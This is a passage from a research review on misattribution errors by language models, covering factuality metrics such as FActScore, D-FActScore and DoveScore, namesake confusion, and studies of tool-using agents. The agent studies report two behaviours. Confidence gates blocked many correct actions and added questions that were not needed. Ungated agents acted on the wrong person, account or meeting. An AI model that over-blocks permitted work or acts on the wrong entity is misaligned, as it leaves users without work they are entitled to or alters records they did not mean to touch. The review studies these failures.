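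Zhao and colleagues compared the methods' verdicts on 786 claims from biographies with the majority verdict of three people who had full internet access. FActScore matched the majority verdict 70% of the time, SAFE 84%, and their own method, BAFE, 89%. BAFE first checks claims against a Wikipedia page, then rewrites and searches for only those the page doesn't support. Zhao and colleagues attribute FActScore's low agreement mainly to its narrow evidence, so the gap between FActScore and the other methods doesn't show how much the rewriting helped.

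Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *VeriFact*, examined the rewriting itself. Four annotators reviewed 451 claims that SAFE had extracted from chatbot answers and found that 12.7% still lacked necessary information. Of these incomplete claims, 38% had an ambiguous entity (about 5% of all the claims) and 51% were missing a condition. For example, SAFE extracted the claim that the price of gold could drop by 20% to 50% or more, but left out the condition that demand for gold jewelry would have to disappear.

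VeriFact adds a repair step. Three language models check for incomplete claims, and a model rewrites any claim that at least one of them flags, using an explanation of what is missing. Liu and colleagues tested this on answers they chose because SAFE handled them badly. GPT-4o classified 70.4% of FActScore's claims as incomplete, compared with 56.7% of SAFE's and 22.5% of VeriFact's. These figures are much higher than they would be for typical text, but VeriFact clearly left a smaller share of claims incomplete.

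When people added the missing context to the claims by hand, 24.9% of the repaired claims received a different verdict. Far fewer claims were supported, and more were contradicted. A claim missing some of its context is often easier to support than what the text actually said, so incomplete claims tend to make a text look more accurate than it is.

*FactReasoner* (Marinescu, Bhattacharjya and colleagues, 2025) also uses a language model to replace pronouns and incomplete names with full names. Its main change is to allow for conflicting evidence when judging claims. Each claim starts with a 50% probability of being true and each passage with 99%. A model estimates how strongly each passage supports or contradicts the claim, and the program combines the results. In one example, one passage supports a claim with a probability of 80% and another contradicts it with a probability of 90%, which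 leaves the claim with a 32% chance of being true. Adding a third passage that contradicts the second raises this to 59%, and the program then counts the claim as supported.

On 157 biographies by ChatGPT, FactReasoner reached an F1 score of 83, compared with 73 for FActScore's judging method using the same Llama model. The gain came from comparing every claim with every passage. A version that compared each claim only with the passages fetched for it scored 71. All the methods judged the same rewritten claims, so this comparison doesn't test the rewriting either.

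### The swapped-value test

The best evidence for this view is a control test in *Beyond Questions* (Giordano and Razniewski, 2026). In the paper's benchmark, language models list as many facts as they can about an entity, each with a subject, a relation and a value. For each fact, a search retrieves the ten most relevant passages from a collection of texts about that entity. A judge, the open model Gemma 4 26B, then labels the fact as supported by the passages, contradicted by them, or neither.

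To test the judge, Giordano and Razniewski gave it 7,479 facts from the Wikipedia articles of 500 entities, and it accepted 91.5% of them. They then replaced the values in such facts with values from other entities under the same relation, so that a person might be given someone else's birthplace. The judge accepted only 2.2% of these 3,065 altered facts.

Apart from any that happened to be true, the altered facts were false of their subjects and true of something else. A judge that checked only whether a value was plausible, or true of anything at all, would have accepted many more. This one appears to have checked the value against the right subject, as the view predicts. In an example of a model's own errors from the same benchmark, GPT-5.4 credited the Donald L. Conner House to the architect Bruce Goff and placed it in Norman, Oklahoma. The judge marked both claims as contradicted, which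 didn't require checking whether they were true of another house.

The control test favored the judge in several ways, though. Giordano and Razniewski left out Wikipedia's disambiguation pages, which list the different things that share a name, and used a language model to screen out other ambiguous names. Each fact stated its subject explicitly, so there was no text to split and no pronoun to replace. And because the passages came from a collection about that subject, the true owner of a swapped value would rarely have appeared in them.

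The swapped values were also easier to reject than typical misattributions, because they could come from any entity with the same relation, however unrelated to the subject. Rejecting an unrelated person's birthplace is probably easier than rejecting a sentence that gives atenolol's route of elimination as metoprolol's.

Because "cannot tell" counts as not accepting a fact, a low acceptance rate also doesn't mean that the judge recognized the rest as false. The judge failed to accept many genuine facts too, when the evidence was messier. It accepted only 56.2% of facts extracted from web pages rather than Wikipedia, which Giordano and Razniewski attribute mostly to failed searches and to noisy or irrelevant extracted facts.

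### What claim checking needs

Claim checking can find a misattribution error only if it is clear whom or what the claim is about. Even experienced fact-checkers can get this wrong. When Min and colleagues had two people check the same biographies, 5% of the disagreements involved two different entities, such as Carlos J. Alfonso and Carlos Alfonso. Several men share the name Dick Hanley, and each claim in the Dick Hanley biography is true of one of them.

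The evidence must also be only about that subject. If the search brings up metformin's label, a judge that overlooks the drug's name will accept the sentence about metoprolol. Min and colleagues examined 30 mistakes by their ChatGPT judge and attributed 17% of them to distracting passages. The judge reached the right verdict in those cases when given only the correct passage. Methods that search the whole web or compare every claim with every passage find more support for true claims, but they also give the judge more passages about other entities.

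Finally, the rewriting model must replace each pronoun with the right name. Suppose a text reads, "Metoprolol is a beta blocker that some patients take alongside metformin. It is excreted unchanged in the urine." Most readers will take "it" to mean metoprolol, which makes the second sentence false. If the model replaces "it" with metformin, the nearest drug name, the claim becomes true. Metformin's label supports the rewritten claim, so the text gets a perfect score despite the error.

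## The view that ambiguous names are the cause and resolving them is the cure

A claim checker has to identify which Dick Hanley a sentence is about, and so does the model that writes the sentence. On this view, misattribution errors begin when the model skips that step. Many people, places and records share a name, and many requests don't specify which one the user means. A system that writes anyway will mix facts about several of them. The remedy is to identify the entity before writing or acting, and to ask the user if the available information doesn't settle it.

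### Names without identifiers

Databases use ID numbers to tell namesakes apart, but a language model learns from text, in which the city of Munich and the 2005 film *Munich* are the same string of letters. Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski (2026), in *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale*, regard this as a structural weakness, because training gives the model no stable identifier for either. They had GPT-5.1 list facts about one entity, then about the entities those facts mentioned, and so on. The result covers about 1.6 million entities, of which 131,990 share a name with at least one other. More than 300 are called "Faculty of Law", each at a different university.

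Their program gives each entity an ID and a short description, and it determines what a name refers to from the fact the name appears in. If "Munich" is listed as a notable work of the actor Mathieu Amalric, it can't be the city, so the program creates a second entry. The researchers checked 100 cases in which the program had matched a name to an existing entry with the same name, and 98 were right. They also checked 100 pairs of namesakes that it had kept apart, and all were different entities. Models can therefore usually separate namesakes when a program requires them to choose and gives them some context.

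Without context, language models can't tell apart two people with the same name. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *When Names Cross Scripts*, asked five models whether two mentions of a name from the Mongol world referred to the same person. Five of the pairs were different people with identical names, such as two called Oghul Qaimish. From the names alone, the models got none of the 25 decisions right. With descriptions drawn from historical sources, they got 24 right and declined to answer once. Five pairs is a small test, but another result also suggests that ambiguous names cause errors. Qwen3-8B correctly separated ten pairs of people when it saw only the descriptions, then wrongly merged them when the researchers added the names.

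### Right tool, wrong entity

Ambiguity does the most immediate harm when an agent acts on a request. Suresh Babu and Indukuri (2026), in *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents*, studied agents that choose the right tool but use it on the wrong person, document or account. They use "binding" to mean connecting a word in the request to an entity, whereas the binding view is about connecting facts to entities inside the model.

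An agent makes a misattribution error if it adds a true note about one company, such as "renewal in progress", to another company's file. The next person to open the file will probably believe it. Emailing the wrong Alex isn't a misattribution error, because the agent hasn't stated anything false.

The study scores the tool and the entity separately. For an action $a$, let $t(a)$ be the tool the agent used and $\hat e(a)$ the entity it acted on, and let $t^\star$ and $e^\star$ be the right tool and the intended entity. The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 if it doesn't. Then

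$$\text{ToolCorrect}(a) = \mathbf{1}[t(a) = t^\star], \qquad \text{EntityCorrect}(a) = \mathbf{1}[\hat e(a) = e^\star],$$

$$\text{EntityBindingFailure}(a) = \mathbf{1}[t(a) = t^\star \wedge \hat e(a) \neq e^\star].$$

A test that looks only at the choice of tool gives full marks to an agent that emails the wrong Alex.

To prevent such failures, Suresh Babu and Indukuri put a gate between choosing a tool and using it. The gate handles the request "email Alex about the launch" as follows.

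1. The agent proposes the email tool.
2. The gate looks up what that tool needs. A recipient is mandatory, while a thread and an attachment are optional.
3. It searches contacts, recent emails and calendars for everyone "Alex" could refer to, and finds Alex Chen on the launch team and Alex Kumar in customer success.
4. It scores how well each candidate fits the request, and records the evidence for the leading one.
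5. It lets the agent send the email only if the best score is above a threshold $\tau$ and also beats the second-best score by more than a margin $\delta$.
6. Otherwise the agent asks which of the two the user means, and mentions their teams so that the question is easy to answer.

Suppose Chen scores 0.8 and Kumar 0.7, with $\tau = 0.6$ and $\delta = 0.2$. Chen passes the threshold, but a lead of 0.1 is too small, so the agent has to ask. The gate in the experiment had no numerical scores. It was an instruction in the prompt to compare the candidates and act only if one had clearly better support.

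The researchers wrote 60 tasks involving email, calendars, documents, customer records and issue tracking. They ran each task with five models (Claude Opus, Claude Sonnet, Llama 3.3 70B and two Amazon Nova models) and six methods, and no model used the wrong tool in any of the 1,800 runs.

| Method | What the agent sees or must do | Tasks completed correctly | Wrong-entity actions |
|---|---|---|---|
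| Direct | Sees all the tools and must act | 74.0% | 26.0% |
| Semantic filter | Sees only tools related to the request | 75.0% | 24.0% |
| Causal filter | Sees only tools needed at this point | 74.3% | 25.7% |
| Entity retrieval | Also gets a list of candidate entities | 74.0% | 26.0% |
| Confidence gate | Acts only if one candidate clearly leads | 31.7% | 0.0% |
| Gate with causal filter and evidence | Must also record evidence for its choice | 26.0% | 0.0% |

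Listing the candidates didn't help at all, because the agent can't tell from a list whether the request fits only one of them. The gates eliminated wrong-entity actions but also prevented many correct ones. Compared with the direct method, the confidence gate prevented wrong actions in 26% of runs and correct ones in 42%.

Some of the lost work was unavoidable because a few requests had no identifiable target, such as one to delete "the old launch plan" when there were several. But the published rates imply that only five of the 60 tasks were of this kind, while the confidence gate blocked action in 68% of runs. The researchers report no unnecessary questions, but they counted a question as unnecessary only if a single candidate fitted the request. On tasks with several document versions, similar accounts or near-duplicate records, the direct method never chose the wrong entity, so asking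 prevented no errors of that kind.

The testbed exaggerates both how often agents fail and how often asking the user leaves a task unfinished. Suresh Babu and Indukuri built it to be ambiguous, and they warn against reading the rates as estimates of how often agents fail in real use. The four methods without a gate had to act even when asking was the only right response. Each run also covered only a single step, so a task counted as incomplete even if a one-word reply from the user would have let the agent finish it.

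Shared names also caused fewer of the errors than the view might suggest. The direct method chose the wrong entity in 20% of runs where people or projects shared a name, and in every run where the target depended on timing. In the timing runs, it typically rescheduled an internal meeting about the launch instead of the launch event. The rates imply that timing and unidentifiable targets account for 65 of its 78 wrong actions. The study is better evidence that vague requests cause errors than that shared names do.

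Researchers disagree about how cautious a gate should be. Many policies have the agent weigh the value of a question against the trouble of answering it, whereas *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) requires the agent to look or ask however unlikely a mix-up is. Given the gates' drawbacks, that seems excessive for opening a document, since the user can close the wrong one, but more reasonable for deleting one.

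### Keeping hold of the right entity

Resolving a name once may not be enough. Suresh Babu and Indukuri's follow-up, *Binding Drift in Multi-Step Tool-Augmented Agents* (2026), tests agents on tasks with several steps, such as finding the account for Northwind Global, adding a note, changing the renewal date and emailing the account's owner. The system also holds an account for Northwind Labs. After the first step, the instructions refer only to "it" or "that account". An agent "drifts" if it starts with the right account and later acts on the other one. If it starts with the wrong account and keeps using it, the error "propagates".

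Across eight models and 200 such jobs, agents drifted in 18% of the runs they had started correctly. In runs with at least three scored actions, the error rate rose from 3% for the first two to 28% for the third. Locking the agent's first choice so that every later step reused it eliminated drift.

The lock increases errors when the first choice is wrong. When the researchers planted a wrong entity at the start of 1,280 runs, agents without a lock took 907 wrong actions and agents with one took 2,746. Some increase was inevitable because a lock preserves the first choice, right or wrong, but the size of the increase varied widely between models and reached 8.5-fold for Claude Opus 4.5.

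It worked much better to have the small model Nova Micro reread the original request before each action and choose the entity afresh from the list of candidates. This cut wrong actions by 79%, to 189. But the number of steps at which agents asked about a target they could have worked out rose from 743 to 2,056, and the share of jobs completed without error fell from 29.2% to 25.2%. The researchers concede that some of the questions may have been reasonable, since the planted history contradicted the request.

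### Whether models notice and ask

A model can recognize that a question is ambiguous and answer it anyway. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) gave ten older models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 1,000 trivia questions, 575 of them ambiguous. Some were ambiguous because of a shared name, such as "Who is Ben Stone?", which could refer to several fictional characters. When asked whether each question was ambiguous, most models recognized roughly 60% to 80% of the ambiguous ones, though they also labeled many clear questions as ambiguous. When simply given the questions, the models nearly always answered. Even the models that asked for clarification most often did so for only about 5% of the ambiguous questions.

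The models produced even fewer clarifying questions when given retrieved passages. They also cited shared names as the source of ambiguity more often than human annotators did. The annotators more often pointed to missing scope, such as whether a question about fighting in the First World War was about one battle or a whole front.

Newer models ask for clarification more often, but how often varies by model. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), three models each worked through 100 sessions of office tasks with missing information. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, and Gemini 3 Flash in none.

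Tao, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *When Search Agents Should Ask*, tested eleven models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on research questions with ambiguous steps. Steps where several entities fit the description were among the hardest to recognize, probably because nothing in the search results contradicts a wrong choice. When a model searched and then asked a simulated user, it got past the ambiguous step 93.4% of the time. It succeeded 56.5% of the time when it guessed immediately and 51.9% of the time when it searched repeatedly before guessing. The models chose when to ask, so they may have asked where a question was most likely to help.

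Deng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *InteractComp*, avoided that problem by forcing models to ask. Each of their 210 questions describes an obscure entity in terms that also fit a more famous one. When models could choose whether to ask, the best of 17 answered 13.73% correctly. When the researchers supplied the missing details, the best score was 71.50%. Forcing models to ask before answering raised accuracy from 14% to 40%. Tao and colleagues got a smaller gain by telling models to watch for ambiguity. The average F1 score for detecting it rose from 45.3 to 64.9, but accuracy on the full questions rose only from 28.6% to 33.7%.

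Success rates can also include correct guesses. *EgoUseBench* (2026) reviews 78 runs in which computer-use agents chose the right item on tasks designed to call for clarification. In 69 of them, the agent chose while at least two different items still fitted the request. It had received a clarifying answer in only three.

A model can also ask which reading of a question is meant only if it has learned about more than one. Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *What Is a Clarification?* with the question "Who voiced the snake in *The Jungle Book*?", whose answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 one. To find out which readings a model has available, they have it list possible answers, write a more specific question for each, and answer those questions afresh. An answer counts only if the model reliably returns to it. If several answers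 count, the model should ask, and if none does, it should decline to answer. Similarly, a model that has learned about only one Dick Hanley can't blend several from memory, but it can still describe the wrong man without detecting that the name is ambiguous.

### Errors between distinct names

The metoprolol sentence is a problem for this view, because asking the user which drug they meant would not have prevented the error. Zhu and colleagues also found that agents quote one phone plan's values for another even after they have settled on a plan.

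Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Right Values, Wrong Places*, tested models on a task with no ambiguity. The models had to regroup lists of 48 labeled records into a hierarchy, much as someone might sort students' grades by school and class. The prompt contained all the information they needed, and a simple program could have done the task. Qwen3.5-9B kept 92.6% of the values but put only 83.5% in the right place. Misplaced values usually moved with the rest of their record, as if a student's name and grade had both ended up under the wrong class.

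A defender of the ambiguity view can reply that the labels were less distinct than they seem. Two schools can each have a Class 1, so a label is unique only in combination with the others. When one record took the place of a missing one, the two usually differed in a single label. After the researchers made every label unique, the number of records put in the wrong group fell from 111 to 8 for Qwen3.5-9B and from 91 to 36 for Ministral 3 8B. In a second hierarchy, these errors disappeared in all three models tested. Similar labels can therefore cause mix-ups even when the full reference is clear. The same may be true of drugs with similar names, although "metoprolol" and "metformin" have much less in common than two classes both called Class 1.

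But completely correct outputs hardly became more common, because the models still left out records or put them outside the hierarchy. Zhang and colleagues also tried sorting the input into the same order as the required output, without changing any names. Qwen3.5-9B went from no perfect outputs to 24 out of 24. Across the three models, no records ended up in the wrong group in the first hierarchy, and only six did in the second. Sorting made the records easier to keep track of without making the labels less ambiguous, so its success fits the binding view better.

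## Whether standard factuality metrics miss misattribution

Claim checking can catch the false sentence about metoprolol but still give a perfect score to a biography that merges two men. Chiang and Lee were the first to demonstrate this clearly, in 2024. They had language models write biographies for names that several people share, then scored each text twice, once accepting evidence from any Wikipedia page and once only from a single person's page.

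### Biographies for 500 shared names

Chiang and Lee drew 500 names at random from Wikipedia's disambiguation pages and called the collection AmbigBio. On average, 4.6 people with Wikipedia pages share each name. For each name, they retrieved the five most relevant 100-word passages from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia and had a model write a biography from them, with citations. They told the model to use only these passages and warned it that some might be irrelevant. They kept the page titles, such as "Dick Hanley (Swimmer)", which the model could use to tell the people apart.

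The Dick Hanley biography gives a birth in 1936, which the swimmer's Wikipedia page supports, and a death in 1970, which the football Hanley's page supports. Chiang and Lee let FActScore check claims against all of Wikipedia, so every claim counts as correct and the biography scores 100%. But a reader would conclude that the swimmer died in his thirties, which neither page supports.

The perfect score depends on accepting evidence from any page. Min and colleagues' program uses evidence only from one person's page, so it should reject at least one of the two dates. But someone has to choose that page, and the name "Dick Hanley" isn't enough to identify it.

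### How D-FActScore works

Chiang and Lee's own metric, D-FActScore (short for Disambig-FActScore), settles who a passage is about before checking any claims. It has five steps.

1. Split the text into atomic claims.
2. Group the claims that a reader with no other knowledge would take to concern the same person.
3. Link each group to the one real person who fits it best.
4. Check every claim in a group against that person's page and no other.
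5. Divide the number of supported claims by the total.

Suppose the $n$ claims of a text $y$ fall into groups $G_1, \dots, G_N$, and let $C_i$ be the page of the person linked to group $G_i$. Then

$$\text{D-FActScore}(y) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{a \in G_i} \mathbf{1}[\,C_i \text{ supports } a\,].$$

The Hanley paragraph reads as a biography of one man, so all its claims form a single group. If it contained only the two dates, each man's page would support one of them, and the score would be 1/2 instead of 2/2. The John Hemming paragraph, which combines three men into one, drops from 100% to 71%. The paragraph about two men called Joseph F. Smith scores 87% on both metrics, because a reader can tell the men apart and the claims about each man form a separate group.

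When a text appears to describe one person, D-FActScore is the largest share of its claims that any one person's page supports. It therefore detects when a text mixes facts about different people, but not when it describes the wrong person. A biography entirely about the football Hanley can score 100% even if the user wanted the swimmer.

The metric also needs its evidence to be sorted by person beforehand. Wikipedia does this by giving each man a separate page, but the open web is not sorted this way. Chiang and Lee give the example of a PhD student who has no Wikipedia page. A checker would first have to work out whether a LinkedIn profile and a list of publications under the student's name belong to the same person.

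### The human and automatic scores

Three freelance fact-checkers scored 300 paragraphs, 100 from each of three models. Chiang and Lee also automated the metric, using GPT-3.5 to split and group the claims. A program then links each group to the person in the retrieved passages whose page supports the most claims, and ChatGPT judges the claims against that page. The table gives the scores in percent.

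| Model | Human FActScore | Human D-FActScore | Gap | Automatic FActScore | Automatic D-FActScore | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 98.3 | 92.1 | 6.2 | 98.7 | 96.3 | 2.4 |
| Tulu-v2-13b | 91.9 | 83.2 | 8.7 | 95.8 | 88.5 | 7.3 |
| Llama-2-13b-chat | 94.8 | 78.4 | 16.4 | 95.3 | 86.4 | 8.9 |

In the human evaluation, Llama scores higher than Tulu on FActScore but lower on D-FActScore. Chiang and Lee explain that Llama's individual claims were accurate because it was good at copying sentences from the passages, but it was worse than Tulu at keeping different people separate. On average, a Llama paragraph drew on information about 1.7 people but read as the biography of one, while a ChatGPT paragraph drew on 2.3 people and presented 2.2 distinguishable ones.

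The paragraphs had about 21 claims each, so Llama's gap of 16.4 points amounts to three or four claims per paragraph. Some of these may not be misattribution errors, because the annotators accepted evidence from any page for FActScore but only from the linked person's page for D-FActScore. A true claim about the right person lowers their D-FActScore if it appears only on another page. The verdicts were also noisy. Two annotators who checked the same ten Llama paragraphs agreed on the number of people 90% of the time but on only 74% of the claims.

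The automatic version found smaller gaps for all three models. It also put Tulu slightly ahead of Llama on both metrics, so the two didn't switch places as they had with human ratings. Chiang and Lee note that automatic judges tend to be more generous than people. Human and automatic D-FActScores correlated at 0.75 across all the paragraphs, which is good enough to compare models but leaves considerable doubt about the score for any single biography.

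Chiang and Lee then ran the automatic version on all 500 names and added two models. The gap was 1.5 points for ChatGPT, 2.3 for Vicuna-7b, 5.7 for Tulu, 8.4 for Llama-2-70b-chat and 8.6 for Llama-2-13b-chat. The larger Llama mentioned more people per paragraph than the smaller one but was hardly any better at separating them. Adding worked examples with shared names to the prompt did not reliably help.

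### Evidence from other models

All five models date from 2023. Nobody appears to have repeated the study with models from 2025 or 2026, so the size of the gap for current systems is unknown.

*AmbigDocs*, a 2024 study, suggests that even the ranking of the old models depends on the task. It used synthetic questions about entities that share a name, along with documents about each entity, and counted merged answers separately. GPT-4 and Mistral did best. GPT-3.5 was among the weakest and often gave merged or ambiguous answers, even though the version of ChatGPT built on it distinguished people so well in Chiang and Lee's biographies.

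*Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (2025) is the closest later test, and its models included Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B. When models answered ambiguous questions from memory, they tended to give only one of the valid answers. Such answers are incomplete but don't mix two entities, so the result neither confirms nor contradicts Chiang and Lee's finding.

### Four ways to miss the error

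A claim-checking metric can miss a misattribution error when the claim's subject is ambiguous, the evidence covers several entities, a rewriting step gives the claim the wrong subject, or an average hides the error. The Hanley paragraph has the first two problems, but either can occur alone, and they need different remedies.

#### An ambiguous subject

*Molecular Facts* (Gunjal and Durrett, 2024) gives the example of a text about the Swedish footballer Ann Jansson that credits her with a medal at the 1986 European Athletics Championships. When a program splits off the sentence "She was a medallist", replacing "she" with "Ann Jansson" isn't enough, because the claim can still match evidence about someone else with that name. The claim also has to say that she is the footballer.

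Gunjal and Durrett measured the effect on 726 claims that Chiang and Lee's annotators had labeled. An automatic checker compared each claim with the pages of all the people who shared the name. The researchers tested the bare atomic claims and three ways of rewriting them: SAFE's method, a simple instruction to add context, and their own method. In their method, GPT-4 Turbo first checks whether several people have the name and identifies what kind of detail would distinguish them, such as a profession or a birth year, then adds only that detail. They also inspected 25 rewritten claims from each method by hand.

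| Form of the claim | Supported claims judged correctly | Unsupported claims judged correctly | Still ambiguous | Needlessly detailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare atomic claim | 77.5% | 22.4% | – | – |
| SAFE's rewriting | 81.3% | 31.9% | 76% | 0% |
| Simple rewriting | 84.3% | 33.6% | 28% | 56% |
| Gunjal and Durrett's rewriting | 81.5% | 38.8% | 24% | 24% |

When given bare claims, the checker wrongly accepted more than three quarters of the ones annotators had rejected. It still accepted about 61% after the best rewriting, so ambiguous subjects can't be the whole explanation. The checker was a small model and may have misread some pages. GPT-4 Turbo also had to rely on its own knowledge to recognize ambiguous names, which won't work for people it hasn't learned about.

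Adding detail isn't a safe remedy, because the checker then has to verify the detail too. If a claim describes Ann Jansson by her birth date and her club, a page about the right woman that mentions neither will no longer support it. Gunjal and Durrett therefore prefer details that many sources are likely to repeat, such as "rugby player" rather than the name of a former team.

#### Pooled evidence

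A claim can name its subject clearly and still pass a factuality check because of evidence about something else. For example, a judge might accept the metoprolol sentence because metformin's label supports it. Zhu and colleagues tested FActScore on answers from shopping agents that had read about several products, and found that it did little better than guessing at flagging unsupported claims.

One remedy is to check each claim only against evidence about its own subject. *It's All Training* (2026) does this for 500 Wikipedia entities. For example, it asks a model "What do you know about Scipio Africanus?" and checks each claim in the answer against the article on Scipio. This should expose a biography that mixes up two people with the same name, because the researchers chose the article before the model answered. An ordinary user who types "Dick Hanley" hasn't chosen an article to check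 the answer against.

Another remedy is to keep the mixed evidence but tell the judge how to handle it. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) instructs the judge to match the entity before comparing any values. If the passages show that a property belongs to "the other referent" and a passage about the claim's own subject contradicts the claim, the judge must reject it. The rule would work for metoprolol, because the drug's label contradicts the false sentence. It is less decisive when the subject's own page doesn't mention the property. For example, a page that gives no date of death doesn't contradict a claimed one, so the judge can only leave the claim unresolved.

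Many metrics still draw on the open web. VeriScore, for instance, checks each claim against ten search results. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, used it to compare five methods of training models to be more accurate. They found that such metrics give credit for supported claims that are irrelevant to the prompt. Filtering out these claims lowered precision by 4 to 15 percentage points for every method that produced long answers. Changing the evidence source also affected the scores more than any training method did.

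These figures show how a weakness in a metric can affect a model, but they don't measure confusion between namesakes, since an irrelevant claim can be anything off the topic. One of the five methods rewards a model for every claim that the evidence supports, relevant or not, and 36% of the resulting biographies contained irrelevant claims. Similarly, a model rewarded for facts about a namesake wouldn't learn from that reward to keep the two people apart.

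#### The wrong subject after rewriting

Rewriting a claim before checking it can also remove the error, as when a model replaces "it" with "metformin" in a sentence about metoprolol. Similarly, a model that has learned about both men named Dick Hanley might rewrite the claim about the death in 1970 as a claim about "Dick Hanley, the football coach", which is accurate but is not what readers would understand from the paragraph.

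Two papers report related faults. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) acknowledges that making claims stand alone can add unsupported information. *MedScore* (2025) reports that when GPT-4o-mini split medical answers into claims by FActScore's method, some claims contained invented information, some had vague references, and some lost a condition that the original sentence depended on. Neither paper counts how often a claim ends up with a different entity as its subject, so the size of this problem is unknown.

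Rewriting can also cause false alarms. Gunjal and Durrett give an example in which a model expanded the claim that an album came out in 2018 to say that the compilation album *Blackpink in Your Area* came out in 2018. If the evidence confirms the year but doesn't mention that the album is a compilation, the checker rejects a correct date. In a test on 812 claims, they estimated that 1.7% to 9.6% had this problem, depending on the rewriting method.

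#### An average that hides one grave error

A misattribution error can be hard to see in the score even when the checker finds it. A text about metoprolol with 19 true claims and one misattribution error scores 95%, the same score it would get if the error were trivial. Averaging over many texts makes the error even harder to see. If one text in ten contains one such error among 20 claims and the rest have no errors, the model's average is 99.5%.

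This is the easiest of the four problems to solve. The checker has already identified the claims to reject, so it only has to list them or give more weight to those that could do more harm.

#### What the swapped-value test avoided

Giordano and Razniewski's swapped-value test avoided all four problems. It used clear names, explicit subjects and subject-specific passages, which ruled out the first three. The researchers calculated the acceptance rate from the altered facts alone, so true facts could not hide the failures. Their result is therefore compatible with Chiang and Lee's. A judge that is good at rejecting swapped values can still approve the Hanley biography if it has to check bare claims against pages about several men.

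### Why citations don't solve the problem

Citation recall, the usual measure for citations, is the share of sentences whose own citations support them. A sentence with no citation counts as a failure. Citation recall can miss misattribution because it judges each sentence separately, so the Hanley biography can pass if each date cites the page of the man it belongs to.

This is an argument about how the measure works. Chiang and Lee say they did not see non-factual texts with high citation recall, and average citation recall in their biographies was only 55% to 73%.

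Their figures suggest that citation recall is a poor guide to how much a model mixes up facts about different people. Llama-2-70b-chat had the highest recall, 73%, but its score fell by 8.4 points when all the evidence had to be about one person. ChatGPT mixed people up least but had a recall of only 57%, so choosing between the two by citation recall would have favored the model that mixed people up more.

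However, a program could flag possible misattribution by comparing the titles of the cited pages, without checking any claims. For example, it could flag a paragraph that seems to describe one person but cites both "Dick Hanley (Swimmer)" and "Dick Hanley (American Football)". It would also flag some correct texts, since a biography may have good reason to cite a page about somebody else.

### True events in a false order

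Mixing facts about namesakes is only one way to make a false text out of true claims. Chiang and Lee mention a sentence that attributes Tokyo's population to Mount Fuji being Japan's highest mountain. Both facts are true, but one doesn't cause the other. Liu and colleagues found that SAFE can drop relations of time and cause between sentences when it extracts claims.

*Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) tested this weakness with a benchmark called MontageLie, which concerns the order of events rather than confusion between entities. In the paper's opening example, Mike is violent toward Amy, they break up, and Amy later goes out with John. The false version contains only events that happened, but it puts the outing first, which shifts the blame to Amy by making the outing seem to have provoked the violence.

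The researchers started with 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes. GPT-4o-mini broke each summary into a list of events. A program shuffled the list, and GPT-4o-mini then wrote a smooth story in which the events happened in the new order. The difficulty depends on how many pairs of events have changed places. For $n$ events, the degree of shuffling is

$$D = \frac{\text{number of reversed pairs}}{n(n-1)/2}.$$

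At the easiest level, $D$ is between 0.80 and 0.90, so the story runs nearly backward. At the hardest level, $D$ is between 0.05 and 0.15, so a ten-event story reverses only three to six of its 45 pairs of events.

Zheng and colleagues scored each metric by its AUROC, which here is the chance that a random true summary scores higher than a random false one. Guessing gives 50% and a perfect metric 100%. FActScore reached 50.5%, about the same as guessing. AlignScore, which checks whole sentences, reached 56.6%. GPT-4o-mini, judging the whole text at once, reached 64.2%, which is still weak. The researchers didn't test any of the strongest models of the time as judges, and current ones may do considerably better.

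Their own metric, DoveScore, separates claims about events from descriptive claims, such as that octopuses have three hearts. It checks both kinds against the source, then compares the order of the true events in the text with their order in the source. If $\alpha$ is the share of claims that concern events,

$$\text{DoveScore} = \alpha\, S_E\, S_{EO} + (1-\alpha)\, S_D,$$

where $S_E$ and $S_D$ are the shares of event claims and descriptive claims that are correct, and $S_{EO}$ is 1 minus the degree of shuffling. Suppose a text has four event claims and one descriptive claim, all true, but two neighboring events have changed places. One of the six pairs is reversed, so the score is $0.8 \times 1 \times 5/6 + 0.2 \times 1$, or about 87%. FActScore would give the same text 100%.

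DoveScore reached an AUROC of 65.3%, nearly 15 points higher than FActScore with the same underlying model, but only one point higher than having that model judge the whole text. At the hardest level, DoveScore scored lower than the whole-text judge, with 57.9% against 58.6%.

DoveScore would probably miss the Hanley error. If its source included both men's pages, they would support the 1936 birth and the 1970 death, and the two events are in the right order. D-FActScore does check whether the claims fit one person, but not how they follow from one another, so a biography of the swimmer with its events rearranged could still score 100%.

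## How often misattribution occurs

Nobody has measured how often language models make misattribution errors in general. Most studies record whether a claim is false, but not whether it would be true of a different entity.

The published rates also have different denominators. Some researchers count false claims, some count answers with at least one false claim, and some count tasks in which an agent went wrong at least once. The choice can change a rate severalfold. Min and colleagues (2023) had people check ChatGPT's biographies, and about 42% of the claims failed on average. *Can Your Uncertainty Scores Detect Hallucinated Entity?* (Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues, 2025) transferred true and false labels from atomic claims to the individual words and short phrases of 157 ChatGPT biographies. Only 15% of these 18,785 units were false, partly because they include words such as "he" and "on",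 which count as correct.

The share of answers that contain an error depends on their length. If each claim has a 1% chance of being false, independently of the others, about 18% of answers with 20 claims will contain an error, as will about 39% of answers with 50 claims. For *HalluTruthQA-4K*, Bekhouche, Bouchekif and colleagues (2026) had experts check 4,000 Arabic answers by the model Fanar-1-9B-Instruct. The experts found errors in 20% of answers with up to five words and in 59% of those with 16 to 30 words. The rate was slightly lower for answers longer than 30 words.

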